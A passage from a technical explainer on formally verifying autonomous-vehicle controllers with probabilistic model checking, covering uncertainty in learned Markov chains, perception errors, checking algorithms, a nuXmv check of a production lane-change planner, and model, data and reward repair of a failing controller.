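If the weights are real counts, the 0.02 probability of going from S0 to S3 rests on 4 encounters out of 200. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5.0%, with the upper end roughly nine times the lower. For the move from S0 to S1, with 98 cases out of 200, the interval is proportionally much narrower, from 42% to 56%. Estimating the 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 encounters.

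Transitions that never occur in the data are worse, because maximum likelihood gives them a probability of zero and a model checker then treats them as impossible. But a controller that fails in 1.5% of encounters still has about a 5% chance of completing 200 encounters without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of 1%, the slow-truck rule's limit, with 95% confidence takes 299 encounters in a row without a failure, assuming the encounters are independent.

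One way to keep this uncertainty in the model is an interval Markov chain, which gives each transition a range instead of a single probability. For S0, the ranges would be

$$0.42 \leq P(S_0,S_1) \leq 0.56, \quad 0.42 \leq P(S_0,S_2) \leq 0.56, \quad 0.005 \leq P(S_0,S_3) \leq 0.050.$$

The three probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all be at the bottom of their ranges. A model checker calculates the lowest and highest probability that the formula holds over all permitted values, and the controller passes only if the worst case meets the bound. Engineers who want 95% confidence in the whole chain need wider ranges than these, because each interval has its own chance of missing the true value.

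Intervals can be too pessimistic, since they allow several transitions to take extreme values at once even when the data make that combination very unlikely. A convex Markov chain is more general. It allows any convex set of probability distributions for each state, which means that if two distributions are in the set, every mixture of them is too. One useful set contains the distributions $f$ that satisfy

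$$\sum_{s'} h_{s'} \log f_{s'} \geq \beta,$$

where $h_{s'}$ is the observed frequency of moving to $s'$ and $\beta$ is a cut-off. This set keeps the distributions that explain the data reasonably well and drops the rest. Lowering $\beta$ makes the set larger.

### A convex model of human drivers

Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, applied intervals and likelihood sets to data from people in a driving simulator. The participants drove four courses. A phone app distracted them with prompts to answer calls or send texts. A Kinect camera recorded the positions of their wrists, elbows and shoulders, and the team sampled the steering angle every 30 milliseconds.

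The researchers sorted similar moments into 150 clusters by dividing each of 50 types of road situation into three types of posture. The road data covered the next four seconds and the posture data covered the previous two. For each cluster, they took the steering over the next 1.2 seconds and used a simplified vehicle model, at about 60 miles per hour, to work out where the car would go. The transition probabilities were the proportions of trajectories that ended in the left lane, in the right lane or off the safe part of the road.

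They then arranged the clusters along a road with a straight section, a right turn, a left turn and another straight section. One version had an obstacle before the first turn. At most positions on the road, the model had one state for an attentive driver and one for a distracted driver, and the driver stayed attentive or distracted throughout the manoeuvre.

Distracted drivers were more likely than attentive ones to leave the road, and the difference varied from person to person. The obstacle raised the risk for all three drivers in the main comparison. The models also captured individual habits, such as one driver who often ended up in the left lane and another who rarely braked. Models with single probabilities gave a much lower risk than models with uncertainty. Intervals gave the most pessimistic results and likelihood sets fell in between, so the team preferred likelihood sets. Because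 the study used three drivers in a simulator, it is better evidence that the method can distinguish driving styles than that its probabilities are accurate for real roads.

The way the team set the intervals has a more basic problem. For an observed probability $p_0$ and a "confidence level" $c$, they used

$$[\,c\,p_0,\ (2-c)\,p_0\,].$$

With $c = 0.95$, an estimate of 2% becomes a range of 1.9% to 2.1%, whether it comes from 4 cases in 200 or 400 in 20,000. The range for 4 in 200 should be 0.5% to 5.0%. Raising $c$ also narrows the range, whereas raising a statistical confidence level widens it. The 95% in Sadigh and colleagues' results therefore doesn't mean that the ranges have a 95% chance of containing the true values. Anyone who reuses the method should calculate the intervals from the counts.

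### States that leave out too much

More data makes the intervals narrower, but it doesn't help if the states are too coarse. S3 in the lane-change chain probably breaks the Markov assumption that only the present state affects what happens next. A car may be in S3 because it never tried to change lane, or because it tried and gave up when another vehicle appeared alongside. The chain gives the car a 90% chance of slowing down at the next step in both cases, whether the car is 5 or 50 metres behind the truck.

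Suppose that nine out of ten cars that reach S3 slow down at the next step, while the tenth has failed to detect the truck and never slows down. The traces in the patent end after two moves, so they would look the same as if every car had an independent 90% chance of slowing down at each step. The chain gives a probability of $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, that a car is still in S3 five steps later, but the true probability is one in ten. Only about 3.5% of encounters pass through S3, so the car would still meet the slow-truck rule's bound of 0.99, but it would fail a bound of 0.999 that the chain passes.

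With longer traces, engineers could compare cars that have just entered S3 with cars that have been there for three steps, or cars that came from S0 with cars that came from S1. If the two groups' next moves differ by more than chance would explain, S3 should be split into two or more states.

Sometimes the missing information can't be observed directly. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli (2012), in *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments*, consider a car driving along a road with a pedestrian on the pavement. The pedestrian's position doesn't show whether they intend to cross, so the model uses one Markov chain for a pedestrian who stays on the pavement and another for one who crosses. It also adds a belief to the state, which is the probability that each chain is the right one. The longer the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the more probable the first chain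 becomes, and once the pedestrian steps into the road, the second is certain.

In their small example with a nine-cell road, the best controller avoids a collision with probability 0.945 if it averages over the two chains according to the belief. If the pedestrian may switch between the chains in the least favourable way, the best achievable probability is 0.903. The same car can therefore pass or fail a bound of 0.92, depending on how the engineer treats the pedestrian's unobservable intention.

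The model grows quickly as its states become more detailed. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) turns a detailed simulation of a human driver into a Markov chain for a two-lane highway. It reduces seven variables to five, including position along the road, speed and a lane variable that can only be left or right. If each of the other four variables has 10 possible values, there are 20,000 combinations, and with 20 values each there are 320,000. The paper warns that verification becomes intractable as the states become finer.

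Intervals can cover some of the error from coarse states as well as the error from limited data. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) learn a system's motion from noisy measurements, divide the space of possible positions into regions, and calculate transition intervals wide enough to account for both kinds of error. The method sorts starting points into those from which the system certainly satisfies the formula, those from which it certainly doesn't, and those for which the answer is unknown. Smaller regions can settle more of the unknown cases but take longer to check. The guarantee holds only if the unknown motion belongs to a certain family of smooth functions. Skovbekk and colleagues tested the method on general dynamical systems, not on cars in traffic, where another driver's decision can change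 the motion abruptly.

### Errors in perception

The lane-change chain assumes that the sensors have detected the vehicle ahead. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) includes detection errors in the chain. In the paper's example, a car approaches a stretch of pavement that contains a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop in the road cell just before that stretch if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise.

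The errors come from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a detector gives each label to each kind of object. This is the one they use for most of their results:

| Detector's label | Pedestrian present | Object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The method builds a separate Markov chain for each column. For every combination of position and speed, it goes through the three possible labels, looks up what the controller would do in response to each, and adds the label's probability to the corresponding transition. For example, suppose a pedestrian is present and the car is moving fast. The controller slows down by one unit if the label is "pedestrian" or "object" and speeds up if it is "empty". The chain then has a probability of 12/15 of moving to a lower speed and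 3/15 of moving to a higher one. In notation,

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y:\,K(s,y)=s'} C(y,x),$$

where $x$ is what is really on the pavement, $y$ the detector's label, $C(y,x)$ the entry in the confusion matrix and $K(s,y)$ the state to which the controller takes the car after receiving that label.

The faster the car may go, the less likely it is to stop for the pedestrian. At a maximum speed of one cell per step, only the last label matters, so the probability of stopping is 10/15, or 67%. A car that starts at ten cells per step needs all of the available distance to stop. It must receive "pedestrian" or "object" nine times in a row, followed by "pedestrian", which has a probability of

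$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895.$$

The paper prints this result as 0.895, or about nine stops in ten, but the car actually stops about one time in eleven. The detector is unrealistically poor because it is meant to illustrate the method. Speed would still have an effect with a better detector, because a slow car gets more labels and has more chances to recover from a wrong one.

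Recall is the proportion of pedestrians that the detector labels correctly, and precision is the proportion of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other. Badithela and colleagues found that higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop for no reason. With their formulas and a maximum speed of one cell per step, a car whose detector has 95% recall and 70% precision stops for a pedestrian 95% of the time and correctly drives past an object 80% of the time. With 70% recall and 95% precision, those figures are 70% and 98%. Maximising recall alone, as is common for safety-critical systems, may therefore cause the car to break the rule against unnecessary stops.

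False stops are also more common when there is an object than when the pavement is empty. The controller slows to one cell per step when it receives the label "object", and at that speed a single wrong "pedestrian" label can stop the car. When it receives "empty", it speeds up, so it takes several wrong labels to stop the car. The confusion matrix alone wouldn't show this difference, because it depends on how the controller responds to each label.

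### Whether successive errors are independent

The figure of 0.0895 comes from multiplying the probabilities for ten labels, which is correct only if errors in different frames are independent. Real detectors' errors probably aren't, because successive camera frames are nearly identical. A low sun that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide them in the next.

A simple test of the independence assumption is to assume the opposite extreme, in which the detector chooses a label once and repeats it in every frame. The fast car then stops whenever that label is "pedestrian", so its probability of stopping rises from 9% to 67%. In this example, assuming independence makes the car look worse than it is.

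With a different controller, the error goes the other way. Suppose a car brakes and keeps braking once any one of ten frames is labeled "pedestrian". If the detector's errors are independent, the probability that it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames is $(5/15)^{10}$, or about one in 59,000. If the label never changes, the probability is one in three. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, because it records how often the detector is wrong but not whether its errors occur together.

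Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, argue that frame-by-frame scores are inadequate, partly because they can miss inconsistencies between frames. In a sequence from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, a detector correctly labelled a cyclist in two frames, then labelled the same person a pedestrian in the third, less than a tenth of a second after the first. They also cite the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The vehicle's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its perception system kept changing her classification and so could not predict her path. To catch such faults, Hekmatnejad and colleagues write requirements that span several frames, for example that an object must receive a class within one second and then keep it.

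The two cases show that labels can be inconsistent, but not how long errors usually last. Developers can measure this on their own recordings by comparing the overall rate of missed pedestrians with the rate in frames that follow a miss. If the overall rate is 33% and the rate after a miss is 90%, the errors are far from independent. Adding the previous label to each state would let the chain use the 90% rate after a miss, but it could require up to three times as many states. The chain still wouldn't capture a detector that misses the same pedestrian for the whole approach, because it would give the detector a 10% chance of recovering at every frame.

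## Calculating whether the model satisfies the constraint

Once engineers have a chain with labels and probabilities, they can check a formula against it without more driving data. Most of the calculation consists of finding the probability that a run from a given state ever reaches one of a set of target states. For the slow-truck rule, the targets are S4, S5 and S6, the states of the lane-change chain in which the car has slowed down or changed lane.

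The other operators reduce to the same problem. "Always $a$" fails exactly when the chain reaches a state where $a$ is false, so its probability is $1 - \Pr[F\,\neg a]$. For "$a$ until $b$", the targets are the states where $b$ is true, and the model checker treats any state where neither $a$ nor $b$ is true as a dead end.

### Solving a Markov chain

Let $x_s$ be the probability of reaching a target from state $s$. The model checker first looks at which transitions exist and ignores how probable they are. It works backwards from the targets, and any state it never meets has $x_s = 0$. It then works backwards from those hopeless states, without passing through a target. Any state it doesn't meet this time has $x_s = 1$, because a run in a finite chain that can't get trapped will reach a target sooner or later. Each remaining state gets a linear equation:

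$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}.$$

Take "eventually reduce speed", whose only target is S4. S5 and S6 have probability 0, because in this chain a car that has changed lane stays in the new lane at its old speed. S3 has probability 1, because a car there either slows down or stays in S3 and gets another chance. That leaves three equations, the last of which is the sum used earlier to check the chain's probabilities:

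$$x_1 = 0.89 \cdot 0 + 0.10 \cdot 1 + 0.01 \cdot 1 = 0.11$$

$$x_2 = 0.78 \cdot 0 + 0.20 \cdot 1 + 0.02 \cdot 1 = 0.22$$

$$x_0 = 0.49 \cdot 0.11 + 0.49 \cdot 0.22 + 0.02 \cdot 1 = 0.1817$$

These sums, like the others on the lane-change chain below, use the reconstructed probabilities. The result is far below 0.8, so the chain fails the rule $\Pr_{>0.8}[F\,\mathit{reducedSpeed}]$. Ghosh and colleagues got the same result using PRISM. The rule would be odd on a real road, because the car fails it mainly by changing lane successfully, which it does 82% of the time.

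Checking the slow-truck rule doesn't require solving any equations. From every state of the chain, the car can still reach a state where it has changed lane or slowed down, so the first stage gives every state a probability of 1. The chain therefore satisfies the 0.99 bound, and PRISM again gives the same result.

A model checker can also solve the equations by removing states one at a time, a method that SRI International describes in its patent. To remove a state $s$ that lies between $s_1$ and $s_2$, it replaces the direct probability $P(s_1,s_2)$ with

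$$P(s_1,s_2) + \frac{P(s_1,s)\,P(s,s_2)}{1 - P(s,s)}.$$

The division accounts for runs that stay in $s$ before moving on. Removing S3 changes the probability of going from S1 to S4 from 0.10 to $0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.90 / 0.90 = 0.11$, which matches the earlier result. The method also works with variables in place of numbers, which makes it useful for repair.

For large chains, solvers usually start from a rough guess and improve it in rounds until the values hardly change. The values may still be far from the answer at that point, because a calculation that converges slowly changes them only slightly in each round. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the tools offer several methods, which trade accuracy against computing time.

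### Adding a deadline

With a deadline of $k$ steps, the calculation becomes simpler. Let $x_s^{(k)}$ be the probability of reaching a target from $s$ within $k$ steps. Targets always have the value 1, every other state starts at 0, and each further step uses the values from the previous one:

$$x_s^{(k)} = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}^{(k-1)}.$$

For the slow-truck rule, this gives:

| Steps allowed | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 | From S0 |
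|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.9833 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.999 | 0.9983 |

The last two entries for the starting state come from these sums:

$$x_0^{(2)} = 0.49 \cdot 0.99 + 0.49 \cdot 0.98 + 0.02 \cdot 0.90 = 0.9833$$

$$x_0^{(3)} = 0.49 \cdot 0.999 + 0.49 \cdot 0.998 + 0.02 \cdot 0.99 = 0.99833$$

The car therefore fails the 0.99 bound with two steps to react and passes with three. Every version of this controller would fail a one-step deadline, because the chain has no direct transition from S0 to a target.

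Suppose the car is 20 metres behind the truck and closing at 5 metres per second, so it would hit the truck in four seconds. If a step lasts one second, the car has at most four steps and passes with a probability of 0.9998. If a step lasts two seconds, it has two steps and fails.

Without a deadline, a car can satisfy the rule even if it reacts far too late. If the chain is changed so that a car in S3 has a 1% chance of slowing down at each step instead of 90%, the car spends an average of 100 steps in S3, driving at full speed behind the truck. The probability of eventually changing lane or slowing down is still exactly 1, because the first stage of the calculation checks only whether a transition exists. With a three-step deadline, the probability falls to 0.966, and the deadline would have to be 126 steps for the altered chain to meet the 0.99 bound.

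### When the model contains choices

For an MDP, the model checker calculates the lowest or highest probability that any policy can produce. For the lowest, the equation becomes

$$x_s = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x_{s'},$$

and for the highest, "max" replaces "min". A claim that something good is likely enough needs the minimum. A claim that something bad is unlikely enough, such as a collision probability below one in a million, needs the maximum. Using the wrong one is a serious mistake, because a high maximum probability of reacting to the truck shows only that some policy would be safe, and the car may not be following that policy.

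The lane-change chain becomes an MDP if its first move is a choice between going left, going right and staying in lane (which leads to S3). With three steps allowed, the probability of reacting in time is 0.999 after going left, 0.998 after going right and 0.99 after staying. The original chain takes a weighted average of the three, 0.9983, and passes. The MDP fails because its minimum is exactly 0.99 and the rule requires more than 0.99. For "eventually reduce speed", the MDP's minimum probability is 0.11 and its maximum is 1.

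If the model also had a "wait" action that kept the car in S3, the minimum probability of ever reacting would drop to 0, because one possible policy is to wait forever.

The same calculation works for an interval Markov chain. At each step, the model checker picks the permitted probabilities that do the most harm. With the ranges given earlier for S0, the worst choice puts as much weight as possible on S3 (0.05) and as little as possible on S1 (0.42), which leaves 0.53 for S2. If the other rows keep their single values, the three-step result is

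$$0.42 \cdot 0.999 + 0.53 \cdot 0.998 + 0.05 \cdot 0.99 = 0.9980,$$

so the car still passes, although a full check would need intervals for the other rows too.

### Formulas with memory

Some formulas depend on earlier events that the model's states may not record. In that case, the model checker translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels along a run and tracks what the formula still requires. For the rule that every slow truck must lead to a reaction within ten steps, the automaton needs twelve states: one for no reaction due, ten for counting down and one for failure. The checker pairs each state of the model with each state of the automaton and calculates the probability of reaching a pair that contains "failure". A model with seven states could grow to 84 pairs. If the rule has no deadline, nothing counts as failure at a particular step, so the checker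 finds the sets of pairs that a run can end up cycling through forever and checks whether the automaton keeps returning to "no reaction due" there. Long formulas can produce very large automata, and Ghosh and colleagues give this growth as their reason for avoiding such combined models.

### Reading a failure

Storm, another widely used probabilistic model checker, returns the same kinds of answer as PRISM, and for an MDP, users of either tool can request the minimum or maximum probability. An engineer can't tell from a bare "false" what to fix. In ordinary model checking, which checks whether something can happen at all, the tool can supply a counterexample, a single trace that breaks the rule. A probability bound allows some traces to fail, so a counterexample has to be a set of failing traces whose combined probability exceeds what the bound allows.

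Under the two-step deadline, three traces in the lane-change chain fail:

| Trace | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S0, S2, S3 | Starts to move right, gives up, keeps its speed | $0.49 \times 0.02 = 0.0098$ |
| S0, S1, S3 | Starts to move left, gives up, keeps its speed | $0.49 \times 0.01 = 0.0049$ |
| S0, S3, S3 | Never tries to change lane, keeps its speed | $0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.0020$ |

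The model satisfies the rule only if its failing traces have a total probability below 0.01. The most probable failing trace is just under that limit, so it isn't enough to show a violation by itself. Adding the trace in which the car abandons a move to the left brings the total to 0.0147, which shows that the model violates the rule. These two traces account for 88% of the failures, so an engineer would look first at why the car gives up a lane change without braking.

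### Why the number of states explodes

Finer states make a model larger, and so does every vehicle added to it. Suppose a model describes the car by three lanes and ten speeds, which makes 30 combinations, and every other vehicle by three lanes, ten speeds and 20 distances, which makes 600. The numbers multiply:

| Other vehicles | States |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 10.8 million |
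| 3 | 6.5 billion |
| 4 | 3.9 trillion |

These figures are illustrative, but any model that combines separate vehicles grows in this way. With three other vehicles, storing one eight-byte probability per state takes about 52 gigabytes, not counting transitions.

Symbolic methods can reduce the burden by storing repeated patterns once instead of listing every state. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues discuss a 2006 analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than 10 billion states, which is more than the road with three other vehicles in the table. They attribute the success of symbolic methods partly to the regularity of such protocols. A traffic model with a different estimated probability on almost every transition has fewer repeated patterns.

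Others estimate the probability from simulated runs instead of calculating it exactly. *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) does this for one controlled vehicle among others on a highway.

### Checking a production planner

Carmakers can also ignore probabilities and check whether a crash is possible at all. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (König, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a check on software under development by Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, with researchers from the Italian institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler. The software was a behaviour planner, which decides when a highway driving system should accelerate, brake or change lane.

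The team checked an excerpt of more than 1,000 lines of C++ that decides on changes to the faster lane. A program translated the code into the input language of nuXmv, a non-probabilistic model checker. The program used comments in the code to match the planner's variables to quantities in the traffic model, so the team could repeat the check whenever the developers changed the planner.

The traffic model had three straight lanes in one direction. Once per simulated second, every other car could take any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s², start a lane change or abandon one. These cars could drive very inconsiderately, but they always had to leave the planner's car able to avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s². Without that restriction, nuXmv would have found crashes that no driver could prevent. The rule was that the planner's car must never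 overlap with a car in front of it.

nuXmv found two ways to break it. The planner kept track of only the nearest car ahead in each lane. In the first crash, that car sped up and began to leave the lane while a car further ahead, which the planner was ignoring, braked hard. The planner took the road to be clearing and accelerated. Tracking two or three cars per lane wouldn't solve the problem, because a longer row of cars could hide a stationary one in the same way. König and colleagues conclude that the following distance has to leave room to brake in the worst case.

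The other crash began when the planner decided to move into the middle lane and waited two seconds before doing so. It checked only the neighbouring lane, which seemed empty, and missed a car moving into it from the far side. A better way of cancelling a lane change would prevent this, as would tracking cars that are between lanes.

The team confirmed both crashes by replaying them in a simulator with the full driving software. They admit that ordinary testing would also have found the faults, though with much more effort. The real planner is confidential, so they published a simplified one of about 100 lines with the same two faults. After correcting the simplified planner, they used nuXmv to prove that it couldn't cause such a crash in the traffic model.

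How long a check took depended on the kind of search. A bounded search looks for crashes only in traces up to a certain length, so it can find a fault but can't prove that there is none. An unbounded search can do either.

| Other cars | Bounded search, average | Unbounded search, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute or less | about 1 to 7 hours |
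| 3 | about 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours (two runs) |
| 4 | about 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days (one run) |
| 5 | about 5 minutes or less | not reported |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes (two runs) | not reported |

The team considered two minutes acceptable for a check on each code change, four hours for a nightly check and five days or more for a release. By that standard, the bounded search is already practical for everyday development. The averages for the unbounded search understate the time it needs, because they leave out runs that the team had to stop. With three or four other cars, the search often ran for days or weeks without finishing. The timed runs also used a planner that still had faults, so the table shows how long nuXmv took to find a crash, not how long it would take to prove that the real planner never causes one. Small changes to the code could double or triple the time.

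The team learned nothing new about the planner from using more than two cars. nuXmv also kept returning essentially the same crash until somebody fixed the cause. To get two different crashes from one version of the planner, the team had to forbid lane changes in one of the checks.

The traffic model assumes that the sensors detect everything correctly and that the car carries out every command exactly. It has no curves or junctions, and it leaves out anything that happens between one second and the next. König and colleagues tried to make the simulated traffic harsher than real traffic because they can identify false alarms by replaying them in the full simulator, but they would miss real crashes if the simulated traffic were too gentle. They haven't established how far they succeeded, and they say it is unclear what a proof in the model means for the actual car.

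König and colleagues' method also depends on the planner being ordinary code. A neural network written in C++ could in principle be translated the same way, but they consider this infeasible for most AI-based planners at present because the checks would take too long and be numerically unstable.

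## Repairing a controller that fails the check

The lane-change chain fails the rule that the car must eventually reduce speed with a probability above 0.8, because its probability is only 0.1817. Ghosh and colleagues use this failure to demonstrate repair, which means finding the smallest change that makes the model satisfy the rule. Engineers can change the chain's probabilities (model repair) or the traces they were learned from (data repair). If the model has a reward function, they can change that instead (reward repair).

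### Changing the probabilities

Model repair adds a matrix of corrections, $Z$, to the chain's transition matrix $P$. Each row of $Z$ must sum to zero, so that the probabilities out of each state still add up to 1. A repair may not create or delete a transition. It can only move probability between transitions that already exist. If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the unknowns in $Z$, the problem is

$$\min_v \; v_1^2 + \dots + v_k^2 \quad \text{such that the chain } P + Z \text{ satisfies } \phi.$$

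A numerical optimiser can't handle "satisfies $\phi$" directly, so the model checker turns it into an ordinary inequality. It does this by removing states one at a time, as before, but with unknowns in place of some of the numbers. The lane-change repair has two unknowns. The first, $p$, moves probability from each of the two lane changes to staying in lane, and the second, $q$, moves probability from completing a lane change to slowing down.

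| Transition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| S0 to S1, start moving left | 0.49 | $0.49 - p$ |
| S0 to S2, start moving right | 0.49 | $0.49 - p$ |
| S0 to S3, stay in lane | 0.02 | $0.02 + 2p$ |
| S1 to S5, complete the move left | 0.89 | $0.89 - q$ |
| S1 to S4, slow down instead | 0.10 | $0.10 + q$ |
| S2 to S6, complete the move right | 0.78 | $0.78 - q$ |
| S2 to S4, slow down instead | 0.20 | $0.20 + q$ |

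A car in S3 always slows down eventually, so removing S3 sends everything that entered it to S4. The probability of slowing down is then $0.11 + q$ from S1 and $0.22 + q$ from S2. Removing those two states gives the probability from the start:

$$(0.49 - p)(0.11 + q) + (0.49 - p)(0.22 + q) + (0.02 + 2p).$$

Multiplied out, this yields the condition that Ghosh and colleagues published:

$$0.8 < 0.1817 + 1.67p + 0.98q - 2pq.$$

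They minimised $p^2 + q^2$ under this condition with AMPL, a modelling language for optimisation problems, and obtained $p = 0.3609$ and $q = 0.0601$. $p$ is larger because, near zero, each unit of $p$ raises the probability by 1.67 and each unit of $q$ by only 0.98. The objective also counts $p$ only once, although $p$ changes three transitions.

After the repair, the controller usually stays behind the truck instead of nearly always trying to overtake. The probability of staying in lane rises from 0.02 to about 0.74, and the probability of each lane change falls from 0.49 to 0.13.

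The published values, with four decimal places, also just miss the bound, giving 0.79992. Rounding $p$ up to 0.361 fixes this, but the smallest repair will always sit right at the bound, with no room for error in the estimated probabilities. An engineer who needs 0.8 should probably set a higher bound in the optimiser.

The repair also makes the car slower to react to the truck. The probability that it changes lane or slows down within two steps falls from 0.983 to about 0.922. Within three steps, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.992, which still meets the slow-truck rule's bound of 0.99, but failures to react in that time rise from about 1.7 to 7.8 per thousand encounters. The optimisation did not prevent this because it included only the formula about reducing speed. Engineers should therefore include all the controller's rules in the same optimisation, or at least check them again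 afterwards.

Ghosh and colleagues then tried the opposite rule, that the car should slow down with probability below 0.1, and the solver reported that no repair existed. That is true only if $p$ and $q$ can't be negative. With $p = 0$ and $q = -0.09$, the probability of slowing down is 0.0935 and every transition probability is still between 0 and 1. The workshop paper doesn't rule out negative values, and the 2018 follow-up by Ghosh and colleagues uses two negative corrections to repair a wireless network example. In the patent, SRI International avoids the reported failure by adding more correction parameters.

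The same method works for a Markov decision process, but a single formula may not cover all values of the unknowns. The model checker then divides the values into regions, each with its own formula, and the optimiser solves each region separately. The optimiser may also stop at a local optimum, a repair that is smaller than similar repairs but not the smallest overall.

### Changing the training data

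Data repair changes the training data but not the learning algorithm. It gives each trace a number between 0 and 1, which is the share of the trace's weight that stays in the dataset. The learning algorithm then estimates the chain again from the reweighted data, and the optimiser looks for the shares that make the chain satisfy the formula while discarding as little data as possible.

SRI International applies this to the rule that model repair supposedly couldn't satisfy, using the eight weighted traces from which the chain's probabilities were reconstructed earlier. If $w_i$ is the weight of trace $i$ and $k_i$ the share kept, the condition is

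$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{slow}} k_i w_i}{\sum_i k_i w_i} < 0.1,$$

where "slow" includes the traces that end in S3, because the chain assumes that those cars slow down later. The solver returned these shares:

| Trace | What the car does | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| S0, S1, S5 | Moves to the left lane | 1 |
| S0, S2, S6 | Moves to the right lane | 1 |
| S0, S3, S3 | Stays in lane at full speed | 1 |
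| S0, S1, S4 | Starts to move left, then slows down | 0.18 |
| S0, S2, S4 | Starts to move right, then slows down | 0.00001 |
| S0, S3, S4 | Stays in lane, then slows down | 0.00001 |
| S0, S1, S3 | Starts to move left, gives up, keeps its speed | 0.00001 |
| S0, S2, S3 | Starts to move right, gives up, keeps its speed | 0.00001 |

The repair works mainly by throwing away the traces in which the car slowed down. With the weights as printed, the probability of slowing down falls from 0.428 to 0.098. (The first figure is higher than 0.1817 because of the misprinted weight of 98.)

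This repair isn't the smallest by SRI International's own measure, which depends on the shares and not on the weights. Dropping all of one trace (S0, S1, S4) and a third of another (S0, S2, S4) also meets the bound and leaves the other six traces unchanged.

The misprint also affects the patent's claim that data repair fails if engineers may drop less than 20% of the data points. This claim fits the printed weights if traces can only be dropped whole, because dropping the heaviest trace with a slowdown removes one of eight traces, or 12.5%, and still leaves a probability of 13%. With the corrected weights, dropping the single trace S0, S2, S4 lowers the probability to 9.3%, so the 20% limit no longer holds.

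The repair causes a more serious problem in S3. It keeps the trace in which the car stays in lane at full speed but discards almost all of the trace in which the car then slows down. In a chain learned from the repaired data, a car in S3 has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of slowing down at each step, down from 90%. About 1 encounter in 900 would reach S3, with the car driving at full speed towards the truck. The slow-truck rule still holds with probability 1 if it has no deadline, and the chain passes the 0.99 bound even with a three-step deadline because such encounters are rare.

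Dropping data makes sense when the data is faulty. SRI International mentions outliers and malicious traces, and engineers can fix a trace's share at 1 if they know it is reliable. But nothing suggests that the traces discarded here were faulty. They were dropped because they conflicted with the formula, even though slowing down behind a truck is usually good driving.

### Changing the reward

The third kind of repair applies to controllers that choose actions to collect reward. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate it on a car that has to overtake a van. States S0 to S4 are successive positions in the right lane, and S5 to S9 are the positions beside them in the left lane. The van is at S2, the manoeuvre ends at S4, and S10 represents leaving the road or failing to return to the right lane in time. (These states are unrelated to those of the lane-change chain.) In each position, the car can go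 forward, move left or move right.

The reward for a state is a weighted sum of three features: which lane the car is in ($f_1$), how far it is from the nearest unsafe state ($f_2$), and whether it has reached the target ($f_3$). Nobody chose the weights by hand. An algorithm inferred them from one expert demonstration by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. In the demonstration, the driver moves left at S1, passes the van and returns to the right lane from S8. The learned reward was

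$$0.38 f_1 + 0.29 f_2 + 1.21 f_3.$$

The best policy for this reward goes forward at S1, straight into the van. To repair it, Ghosh and colleagues looked for the smallest change in the weights that makes moving left at S1 more valuable than going forward:

$$\min |\theta^* - \theta| \quad \text{such that} \quad Q(S_1, \text{left}) > Q(S_1, \text{forward}).$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the weights before and after the repair, and $Q$ is the expected total reward if the car takes that action and then follows the policy. Only the weight on distance from unsafe states changed, rising from 0.29 to 0.39, and the new policy moves left at S1.

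The original policy was less dangerous than it sounds because it also moved left at S0, where the car starts. If every action works as intended, the car is already in the left lane when it draws level with S1, so it never makes the faulty choice. The repair matters if something, such as a failed lane change, puts the car in S1.

The constraint compares two actions in one state, so somebody had to know beforehand that S1 was the problem. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a general version for rules about whole trajectories. If $P(U)$ is the probability of trajectory $U$ under the learned reward, the repaired probability is

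$$Q(U) \propto P(U)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_l \lambda_l\,[1 - \phi_l(U)]\Big),$$

where $\phi_l(U)$ is 1 if the trajectory obeys rule $l$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_l$ is the importance of the rule. (This $Q$ is a probability, not the value of an action.) Trajectories that obey every rule keep their relative probabilities, while those that break a rule become very unlikely when $\lambda_l$ is large. A new reward is then estimated from the adjusted probabilities. The overtaking example doesn't test this version.

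### Whether the repair reaches the road

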